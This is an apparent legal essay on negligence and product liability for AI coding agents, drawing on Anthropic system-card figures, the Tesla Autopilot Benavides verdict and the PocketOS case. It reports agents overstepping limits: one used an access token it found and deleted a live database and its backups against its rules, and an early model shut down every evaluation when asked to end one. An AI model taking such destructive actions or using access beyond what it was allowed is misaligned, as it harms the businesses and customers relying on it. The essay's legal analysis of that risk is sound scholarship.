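In the great majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative design. An approval step is the easiest alternative to describe, and an integrator can add one. Usually, only the developer can change how often a model attempts destructive actions.

Test results for recent Claude models suggest that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often three models failed a test of destructive actions on production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2%, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8%.

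The improvement looks smaller in another of Anthropic's tests, which had the models continue from recorded sessions in the coding agent Claude Code. Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40–48% of the time in that test, and Mythos Preview did so 18–25% of the time. A plaintiff would prefer to show a jury the tenfold improvement, while Anthropic would prefer to show the twofold one. Neither figure measures how the models behave in ordinary work, because Anthropic selected the situations.

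A better new model does not prove that the developer could have built it earlier. Massachusetts jurors, for example, have to judge a product as it was when it left the maker. The history of Mythos Preview is more useful to a plaintiff. According to the same summary, the most severe incidents involved early versions, before Anthropic applied its most effective training against such behaviour. In one, someone asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it took down every evaluation for every user. Comparing a model before and after extra training is close to comparing a machine with and without a guard. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, about the training method when it released the model that caused the harm.

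Researchers at Anthropic also found that strengthening internal patterns of activity associated with calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. An expert witness could cite these results to show that the behaviour can be adjusted. But they come from a laboratory, and extra deliberation takes time and computing power.

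Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is better evidence that a safer model was commercially practical, because it was available to the general public. Its system card reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and fewer unnecessary refusals, so the model did not become safer simply by declining more work. It also did better on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests. However, the model on its own was somewhat easier to manipulate with malicious instructions hidden in material it read, and Anthropic relied on additional safeguards to close the gap in practice. The company could cite this to show that a model safer in one way may need extra protection in another.

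Proving that a particular training method would have prevented an accident may be too expensive for most injured people. To get around this, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a negligence claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something very like an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. An agent that steals a password to get round a restriction would be a good candidate for this rule, but one that misreads an ambiguous request to tidy up a folder probably would not.

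### Using the next model as evidence

Plaintiffs will often want to show the jury that the developer's next model was safer. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars them from using an improvement made after the injury to prove that the earlier product was defective or needed a better warning, or that its maker was careless. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise put off safety improvements for fear of helping the people suing them.

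The plaintiff can still use a later improvement to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the maker disputes this. Anthropic could try to keep evidence of Opus 4.8 out of a case about Opus 4.6 by conceding that a safer model was possible and arguing that Opus 4.6 was still reasonable. If it argued that nobody could have built a safer model, the plaintiff could introduce Opus 4.8 to rebut that claim.

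The federal rule, Rule 407, applies only to improvements made after the injury. If Opus 4.6 destroyed a customer's data in June 2026, the rule would not exclude evidence of Opus 4.8, which had already been on the market for several days. It also generally does not exclude evidence of a competitor's safer product. State courts have their own rules, and California lets plaintiffs use later improvements as evidence in strict liability cases.

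Goodrich's tyre left the factory once, but a hosted AI model runs on computers under the developer's control every time a customer uses it. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the developer supplies the product afresh with each task and should be judged by what it could have offered that day. The developer would reply that customers often want an old model to stay available because they have tested their software with it. That reply would be fairly convincing if the developer had told customers that a safer version existed and how it differed.

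### Useful products that nobody can make safe

Developers can answer that AI agents are among the products that no one yet knows how to make completely safe. Under comment k to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings. The comment's main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but was plainly worth giving to someone who would otherwise die.

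Courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs and other medical products. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2023) describes how it blocked design claims against drug makers for a time, until plaintiffs' lawyers began to weaken it. A developer could get some of the same protection from comment l, under which an adequate warning is normally enough when the maker cannot reasonably remove the risk through design.

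Nobody can train a language model that never exceeds its instructions, but this excuses only the risk that nobody could have removed. If the best training available would have reduced a model's failure rate from 8% to 1%, only the last percentage point was unavoidable. A patient who needed the old rabies vaccine also could not undo an injection, whereas an agent's users can keep backups and require approval for dangerous actions. A developer relying on comment k would therefore have to explain why its product did not come with such protections.

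Over-eagerness may also be hard to separate from what makes an agent useful. The persistence that leads an agent to find a way around a broken web page may also lead it to use somebody else's password. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would be very safe but not useful enough to be worth buying. The Texas Supreme Court noted in *Martinez* that Texas law does not require a maker to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe.

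The results for Opus 4.8 count against this argument, because the model became both more capable and less reckless. But a lower failure rate does not always mean a lower risk. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, that model behaved more as Anthropic intends than any earlier release, but also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a more capable model can do more damage and people tend to supervise it less. If failures in the worked example became ten times rarer but each destroyed ten times as much, the expected loss would still be $10 a task. Anthropic urged the selected customers with access to Mythos Preview not to leave it unmonitored where it could do harm that is hard to reverse.

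That advice leads to the developer's best argument, which is that the deployer can often add the guard more cheaply. A bank knows which databases it cannot afford to lose and can require approval for those alone, while a developer would have to interrupt everybody. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus company had decided not to buy an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus later injured one of its drivers. The court held that a maker is not liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if three conditions are met:

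- The buyer knows the product well and knows that the equipment is available.
- The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the equipment in some normal uses.
- The buyer is able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in its own circumstances.

A bank that turned off an agent's approval step would probably meet these conditions if the developer had explained what the step was for, but a landlord who had never heard of the step would not. Even a well-informed landlord might leave it off for a bad reason, because he would pay the 50 cents a task while the tenant would suffer most of the harm. If the developer turned the step on by default, the tenant would have some protection unless the landlord turned it off.

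## Tesla's Autopilot: a jury divides blame between a warned driver and the maker

A confirmation step protects people only if someone checks what the agent is about to do. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, has the same weakness, because it relies on the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver who had accepted this condition looked away, and his car killed a woman. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla.

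### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Florida. Autopilot was on. It would normally have kept the car to 45 mph on a road like this, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple who had got out to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

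Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake for them or sound an alarm. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) explained that this detection ran in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car.

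### What Tesla told the driver, and what he admitted

Tesla had warned of much the same kind of accident. In the owner's manual, which drivers opened on the car's touchscreen, it said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". It also said that the cruise control might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on the feature to avoid a collision could kill someone.

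The car also displayed shorter messages. Before first using Autosteer, McGee had to switch it on while parked and accept its limitations. Each time he used it afterwards, the screen displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. If he ignored this for too long, the car sounded chimes and eventually locked him out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive. By Tesla's count, he received one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the crash. Most must have come early, because the pretrial order mentions only one in the final 66 seconds, which came when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

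McGee admitted nearly everything Tesla needed to argue that he was at fault. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that watching the road was his job. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up.

But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. Judge Bloom suggested that jurors might see him as a ship's captain who knows he is responsible for the voyage but trusts his first mate to step in. A business that clicks to accept an AI developer's terms can likewise accept responsibility for a system and still be wrong about what it will do.

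### Why the plaintiffs blamed the design

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot should not have worked on Card Sound Road. The manual warned against using Autosteer on such roads, but drivers could still switch it on. The software could apparently distinguish between types of road, since it applied the 45 mph limit there. Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already worked only on approved roads, a restriction known as geofencing. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, had recommended limits of this kind to Tesla and five other carmakers, along with better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention, but Tesla did not reply.

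The plaintiffs also criticised how Autopilot monitored drivers. It had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the system. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three lockouts.

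Tesla answered that the car had sensed McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. This arguably helped the plaintiffs, because McGee was looking for his phone at the time, and a system that checks only a driver's hands would treat him as attentive.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, later reached a similar view of Autopilot in general, finding that it encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep their attention on the road. Tesla objected that this finding came five years after the crash, whereas the standard under Florida law is what was technically possible when the company made the product.

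### Why the warnings did not end the case

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because every driver knows it is dangerous to look away from the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she was not convinced that this danger was obvious.

She found the messages on the car's display "more akin to instructions than warnings", because they told drivers what to do without mentioning that someone could be hurt. A setup screen that only tells a business to review its agent's actions would have the same fault.

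The manual did mention injury and death, and its wording seemed clear to Bloom, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, someone who has not read a warning usually cannot blame the accident on its wording. That rule would help an AI developer whose customer never opened the system card. But there is an exception if the person did not read the warning because of how the company delivered it. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom left the issue to the jury. Tesla made the good point that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

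### Advertising the driver may never have seen

Tesla's publicity had given a different impression from its manual. One commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

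There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, though he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving a Tesla hands-free. Bloom held that this lack of evidence was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, because obviousness depends on what a reasonable consumer would think, and a company's publicity can influence consumers in general. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer claimed that everyone knows agents need supervision, a business could respond by pointing to advertisements it had never seen.

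The evidence that drivers were confused was weaker than the publicity might suggest. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' expert on human behaviour conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. Tesla also argued that Musk had mostly been talking about future cars. Still, if even 7% of owners believe that their car drives itself, many people are in danger.

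### What the jury awarded

The jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Under comparative fault, Tesla owed only its third, about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jurors also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Tesla's total came to about $243 million, roughly four times the $60 million settlement it had reportedly turned down before the trial.

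Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reads the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted the criticisms of Autopilot's design. That is plausible, but Tesla complains that nobody can tell which theory the jurors relied on. They may have faulted Tesla for relying on warnings when it could have built a safer system, rather than for the warnings themselves.

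Tesla's best argument was about causation. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla said that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash under those conditions, and that only one of more than 70 models with driver-assistance systems used geofencing. It warned that companies would abandon safety features if they had to pay whenever one emboldened a reckless driver. Bloom had decided before the trial that a defect need only be a substantial cause of an injury. On this evidence, jurors could have decided either way on whether McGee would have been paying more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road or had monitored him better.

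The punitive damages are more open to challenge. To award them, the jury had to find gross negligence, and the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that jurors were instructed to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger when setting the amount. But earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, partly because the company had "repeatedly warned against misuse". Tesla argued that the evidence in the two cases was practically the same. If the federal appeals court agrees, a clear warning may protect a company from punitive damages even when the company is still liable for the harm.

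Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is far more than the $200 million punitive award, so the cap would matter only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the losses. It would then reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

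### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, held in California in October 2023. The driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on the company. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. That may have made jurors more sympathetic, though two trials with such different facts cannot prove it.

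Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has settled several cases before they reached a jury. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed. The settlement's terms are confidential, so it shows only that Tesla preferred not to risk a trial.

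Tesla has also stopped using the name Autopilot in California. The state had been about to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days over misleading marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026).

A newer case may test the limits of *Benavides*. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Texas and killed her. The driver says Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Tesla has a stronger defence in this case because McGee had pressed the accelerator lightly enough that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged.

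### The people who received no warning

Benavides Leon and Angulo never agreed to rely on Autopilot, and nothing in the manual could have helped them. Florida law still let them sue Tesla over what it had failed to tell McGee. Judge Bloom cited an earlier case in which a bystander with breathing problems sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace. A tenant in Florida could probably sue an AI developer similarly over what it failed to tell her landlord.

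Bloom dismissed the couple's negligent misrepresentation claim over Tesla's publicity because they had not relied on anything the company said. So a third party may be able to use misleading advertising as evidence that a danger was not obvious to the user, but not as grounds for this kind of claim.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible for a danger that came from its customers' behaviour. Some drivers relied on Autopilot too much, and Tesla had reason to know this from accident investigators and its own records. Over-reliance was therefore a foreseeable use of the product, even though the manual forbade it. McGee's carelessness reduced what Tesla owed for the couple's losses by two-thirds.

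### Whether people can supervise reliable automation

Research suggests that what McGee did was an extreme form of a common mistake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues asked people to supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

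Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so an eye-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive. But neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers saw the obstacle but didn't realise they had to act, because they had expected the car to deal with it.

Most of the drivers avoided the object, and people may trust a car more on a test track than on a public road, but a warning that fails more than a quarter of the time is a poor safeguard against a deadly accident. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may do worse, because a line of text about a database is harder to recognise as a danger than a stationary car. The study can't show how much worse, but it suggests that a developer should not assume a business will catch an agent's rare mistakes just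 because it has read about them.

### How a business differs from a driver

McGee could take control at any moment, and the parties agreed that in the last five seconds he was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash. A business can't step in like this when its agent works overnight, and even someone watching the screen may not be able to read a command before the agent runs it. Telling a business to supervise its agent at all times is less realistic than telling a driver to watch the road.

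This doesn't always help the business. McGee's lapse lasted seconds, whereas a business has time to decide what its agent can reach. A jury could reasonably assign more than 67% of the fault to a landlord who knew that an agent ignored limits and connected it to the ventilation anyway. His share should be much smaller if the agent reached the ventilation by a route he could not have expected.

Restricting an agent would also be harder for a developer than restricting Autopilot would be for Tesla. Tesla's cars could apparently detect what kind of road they were on, but a developer often cannot tell whether a database is for testing or holds a company's only records.

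McGee's 23 lockouts may be the most useful part of the case for someone suing an AI developer. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers may have similar records, showing for example that a customer approves every request within a second or keeps restoring files the agent has deleted. A developer that sees this and does nothing will be in much the same position as Tesla. It has a much better excuse if its contract with the customer forbids it from looking at those records.

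## The PocketOS database deletion: four companies and their customers

The Miami jury divided the blame between one driver and one manufacturer. An accident with an AI agent can involve more companies, most of which have contracts with one another. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent was part of Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. All four companies could have done something to prevent the loss, but if it had been permanent, their contracts would probably have left PocketOS to bear most of it.

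### Nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the software. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, not knowing it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and Railway's backups of it. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest copy Crane could recover at the time was three months old.

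On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway had kept separate copies off site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

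Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion request came with a valid token and that Railway's system carried it out immediately. The account of what happened at PocketOS, including the task and rules the agent had been given, comes mainly from Crane. The news reports add Railway's confirmation but no independent examination of the agent's logs.

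Crane's best-known evidence is the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version and that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and may try to please the user. The confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is somewhat better evidence of the agent's instructions, because Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published ones and his own. One of those rules banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, though any engineer would have understood the rule's purpose.

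Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

### What each company could have done

Railway probably had the least expensive precaution available. It waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but erased the volume at once when software sent the same order. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the system to carry out their orders. But Railway extended the delay to software within days of the accident, which suggests that the change was neither difficult nor expensive. Because the website delay existed before the accident, PocketOS could show it to a jury without relying on the later change.

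Railway also had reason to expect this kind of accident. The day before, it had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform, and Crane says Cooper's first reaction was "We have evals for this", meaning tests. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes the backups, though Crane complains that this was buried.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. But he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than PocketOS needed, and that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Even on Railway's account, PocketOS could reasonably claim that Railway gave it too little warning.

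PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, which is cheap for a small company and would have limited the damage whatever caused the deletion. It could also have kept the token where the agent could not find it. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but as he says in criticising Cursor, a written rule does not stop an agent that ignores it.

Cursor could have made its agent ask before using a password it had come across or sending a deletion order to an outside service. This would have interrupted users more often, and a filter that recognises every destructive command is hard to write. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions harmful to live systems. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrain the agent, after the agent had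 carried on despite being told to run nothing. If he is right about both, Cursor was advertising protection that it knew could fail.

Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 4.6 had used somebody else's access token, so the company knew about this behaviour. It could have trained the model further before releasing it, which would have cost far more than Railway's delay but would have protected customers of every cloud provider. But Anthropic could not have known that a Railway token for web addresses could also delete a database.

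### Whether the system card would have helped

Crane had probably not read Anthropic's warning. He doesn't mention the system card in his post, although he discusses Cursor's and Railway's documentation at length. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and in the post he treats the choice of model as a precaution in itself, arguing that nobody can tell PocketOS it should have used a better one.

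He was also unlikely to receive the warning through Cursor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a business that builds on Claude to tell its users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them, but don't require a similar warning about unapproved actions. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor list several limits of AI models, including errors and trouble with idioms, but not a tendency to exceed instructions. Anysphere added that list in June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*), months before Opus 4.6 existed. Anthropic would therefore need other evidence that it had relied on Cursor, as the sophisticated intermediary defence requires.

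The closest thing to a warning in Cursor's terms is about a feature that runs the agent's code without asking for approval. Customers who turn it on accept all the risks, including "data loss". This names the harm but does not mention that the agent may look for other people's passwords. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had the feature on.

Reading the card might have led Crane to remove every token from the agent's reach, as a cautious engineer would have done after learning that the model had borrowed a token from a colleague. But Crane thought this token could only manage web addresses, so he might well have left it in place. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored it if they had known what it could do, and only Railway could have told them.

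The card might have reassured him, because Anthropic had found Opus 4.6 more consistently cautious than its predecessor about wiping storage volumes, the same action that destroyed PocketOS's data. PocketOS would therefore struggle to prove that delivering the card better would have prevented the loss. Anthropic would find it equally hard to show that PocketOS had knowingly accepted the risk. Anthropic would do better to argue that any software company should restrict an agent's access and keep separate backups, which would be true even if the card had never been published.

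### What the contracts say about losses

Contracts would probably matter more than the card in a dispute between these companies. The versions of the terms described here date from later in 2026, so details may have differed in April. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms, records that in January Cursor's terms already made users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Its page on Anthropic's *Limitation of Liability Cap* shows the same cap as the later version.

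Anysphere provides Cursor "as is" and excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. It caps its liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more. A company paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. The cap applies to claims in tort as well as contract.

Some businesses sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* instead of its standard terms. Both make customers bear the risks of automatic execution, but only the agreement includes a promise that Cursor will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If PocketOS signed the agreement, it could argue that the failed guardrails broke that promise.

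Anthropic's terms apply to its direct customer, presumably Cursor in this case, though a customer that large may have negotiated different terms. The standard terms exclude damages for lost data and profits, even if the loss was foreseeable, and cap other damages at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Cursor's fees would almost certainly exceed $1 million, so the exclusion of lost data matters more to Cursor than the cap.

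The companies also promise indemnities, or agreements to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic will defend customers against claims that Claude's output infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that Claude deleted something. Customers, in turn, must cover any outsider's claim against Anthropic "related to" the inputs that they or their users provided. Anthropic could argue that this includes a claim over what the agent did with PocketOS's instructions and files. If a court agreed, Cursor would have to pay Anthropic's share of the damages as well as its own, with no cap. Cursor would answer that the clause is meant for unlawful inputs, and that such general wording should not relieve Anthropic of liability for its own carelessness.

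Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, which can negotiate, insure themselves or choose another supplier. Exceptions for fraud and deliberate harm are common, and some states add gross negligence. PocketOS has a reason to investigate what Cursor knew about its guardrails, because a deliberate lie about them might make the cap unenforceable.

### Losses that are only financial

Under the economic loss rule, tort law often gives no remedy to someone who has lost only money, even when there is no contract. The rule stops people from using tort law to escape their bargains, and it keeps one accident from leading to an unlimited number of claims.

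The Texas Supreme Court applied it in 2014 to a builder after mistakes in an architect's plans delayed the builder's work on a Dallas light rail line. The builder and the architect each had a contract with the transit authority but not with each other. The court thought the builder should have protected itself in its own contract. PocketOS is in a similar position towards Anthropic, since both deal with Cursor.

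The rental firms would face the same rule if they sued anyone other than PocketOS. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade, but suffered no property damage, when a leak at a nearby gas storage site led thousands of residents to move away temporarily. The rental firms could cite a 1979 decision in which the same court let an airport restaurant sue a builder for finishing late, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. But that builder was working on the restaurant's premises, whereas Cursor's agent was doing a routine job not meant for any particular rental firm.

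PocketOS and the rental firms could also argue that their data was property and that the agent destroyed it. The rule does not generally protect someone who damages another person's property, but courts have not settled whether deleted files count as property.

### Who would pay for a $1 million loss

In a hypothetical version of the case, Railway has kept no off-site copies and PocketOS loses $1 million for good. A jury puts 40% of the fault on PocketOS, 30% on Railway and 15% each on Cursor and Anthropic. These shares and the other figures below are invented.

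If tort law alone decided the case, PocketOS would recover $600,000: $300,000 from Railway and $150,000 each from Cursor and Anthropic. But Cursor's contract caps its payment at $1,200. If Railway's contract also limits its payment to $2,000, and the economic loss rule blocks the claim against Anthropic, PocketOS recovers $3,200 and bears the remaining $996,800 of its loss.

If a court let the claim against Anthropic go ahead, Anthropic would owe its full $150,000, because it has no contract with PocketOS and therefore no cap on its liability. The company furthest from the accident would then pay far more than the two that dealt with PocketOS directly. Model developers have good reason to ask integrators to extend their liability caps to cover them. Anysphere's business agreement already extends its warranty disclaimers to its AI model suppliers.

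Next, suppose a rental firm has lost the $1 million and a court allows it to sue all four companies. The firm did nothing wrong and never agreed to Cursor's, Railway's or Anthropic's caps, though PocketOS may have a cap in its contract with the firm. Leaving that possible cap aside, the result depends on the state.

California makes the companies jointly liable for financial losses, so the firm could collect the full $1 million from Anthropic alone. It might instead pursue Cursor, whose maker now belongs to SpaceX, according to Stratechery's *Anysphere*. If PocketOS went bankrupt, the others would normally cover its $400,000 share in proportion to their own fault. Railway would then pay $500,000, and Cursor and Anthropic $250,000 each.

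In Texas, liability is generally several, so a defendant pays only its own share of the damages unless it bears more than half the fault. Under this rule, if PocketOS went bankrupt, the rental firm would recover $600,000 and lose the rest.

Cursor might try to recover its share from PocketOS. Its standard terms require customers to cover claims arising from their misuse of the tool or breach of the terms. But Texas law governs those terms, and it generally allows an indemnity to cover a company's own negligence only if the contract specifically states this, which Cursor's does not.

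An adequate warning could change the shares. In this example, the jury blames Anthropic mainly for saying too little:

| Who received an adequate warning | PocketOS | Railway | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Cursor only | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Cursor and PocketOS | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Anthropic's share of the loss falls from $150,000 to $50,000 once Cursor knows about the danger. If Cursor passes the warning on to PocketOS, Cursor's share falls and PocketOS's rises. Railway's share stays the same, because a warning about the model does not excuse the missing delay. If the jury instead blamed Anthropic for the model's design, the warning would reduce Anthropic's share much less.

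If there were no contracts, a good warning would reduce PocketOS's recovery from $600,000 to $450,000 in California and eliminate it in Texas, where a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault loses the whole claim. But with the caps in place and the claim against Anthropic blocked, PocketOS would get $3,200 in California whether or not anyone had warned it.

The rental firm recovers $1 million in every row if all four companies can pay. But if PocketOS is bankrupt and the others pay only their own shares, the firm recovers $600,000 when nobody was warned and $450,000 when PocketOS was warned. The warning leaves the firm $150,000 worse off, though it is innocent, because more of the fault falls on the company that cannot pay.

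### Other proposals for dividing the fault

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts start from the interaction log, a timed record of a user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. A log would be much better evidence than the agent's confession. Courts would use it to find the harmful step and ask four things about it:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Did a chain of recorded steps connect the harmful one to that goal?
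- Was it within the permissions the person had granted?
- Was it a high-risk action, such as one that cannot be undone, taken without confirmation?

Yao's method fits the PocketOS case fairly well, though Yao does not discuss it. On Crane's account, he had set a goal and the agent deleted the volume to reach it, without permission or confirmation. Yao compares an agent like this to an independent contractor, who is told what to achieve and chooses how. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would fall mainly on whoever built the agent without adequate limits. If the agent had abandoned its task for some unrelated aim, Yao would treat it like an employee on a private errand and hold the developer strictly liable.

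The comparison with a careless contractor is less natural than it looks because an agent, unlike a contractor, cannot be sued. Someone therefore has to decide which company takes the contractor's place. Yao refers to the developer, tool provider or deployer, which leaves largely open how to divide responsibility among Anthropic, Cursor and Railway. The paper also doesn't address liability caps or the economic loss rule, which would decide most of PocketOS's own claim.

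Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful here. It would require agents to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain they are, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold lost or edited records against the company that controls them. If Crane is right that nobody approved the deletion, Cursor's agent would probably have failed the first requirement.

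A warning counts under this standard only if it leads to a real choice. A user who knowingly lets an agent act without approval may bear more of the fault, but only if the consent is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A general clause about automatically executed code probably would not qualify, and a system card the user had never opened certainly would not. Yao admits that the standard is untested and that people may stop reading confirmation requests.

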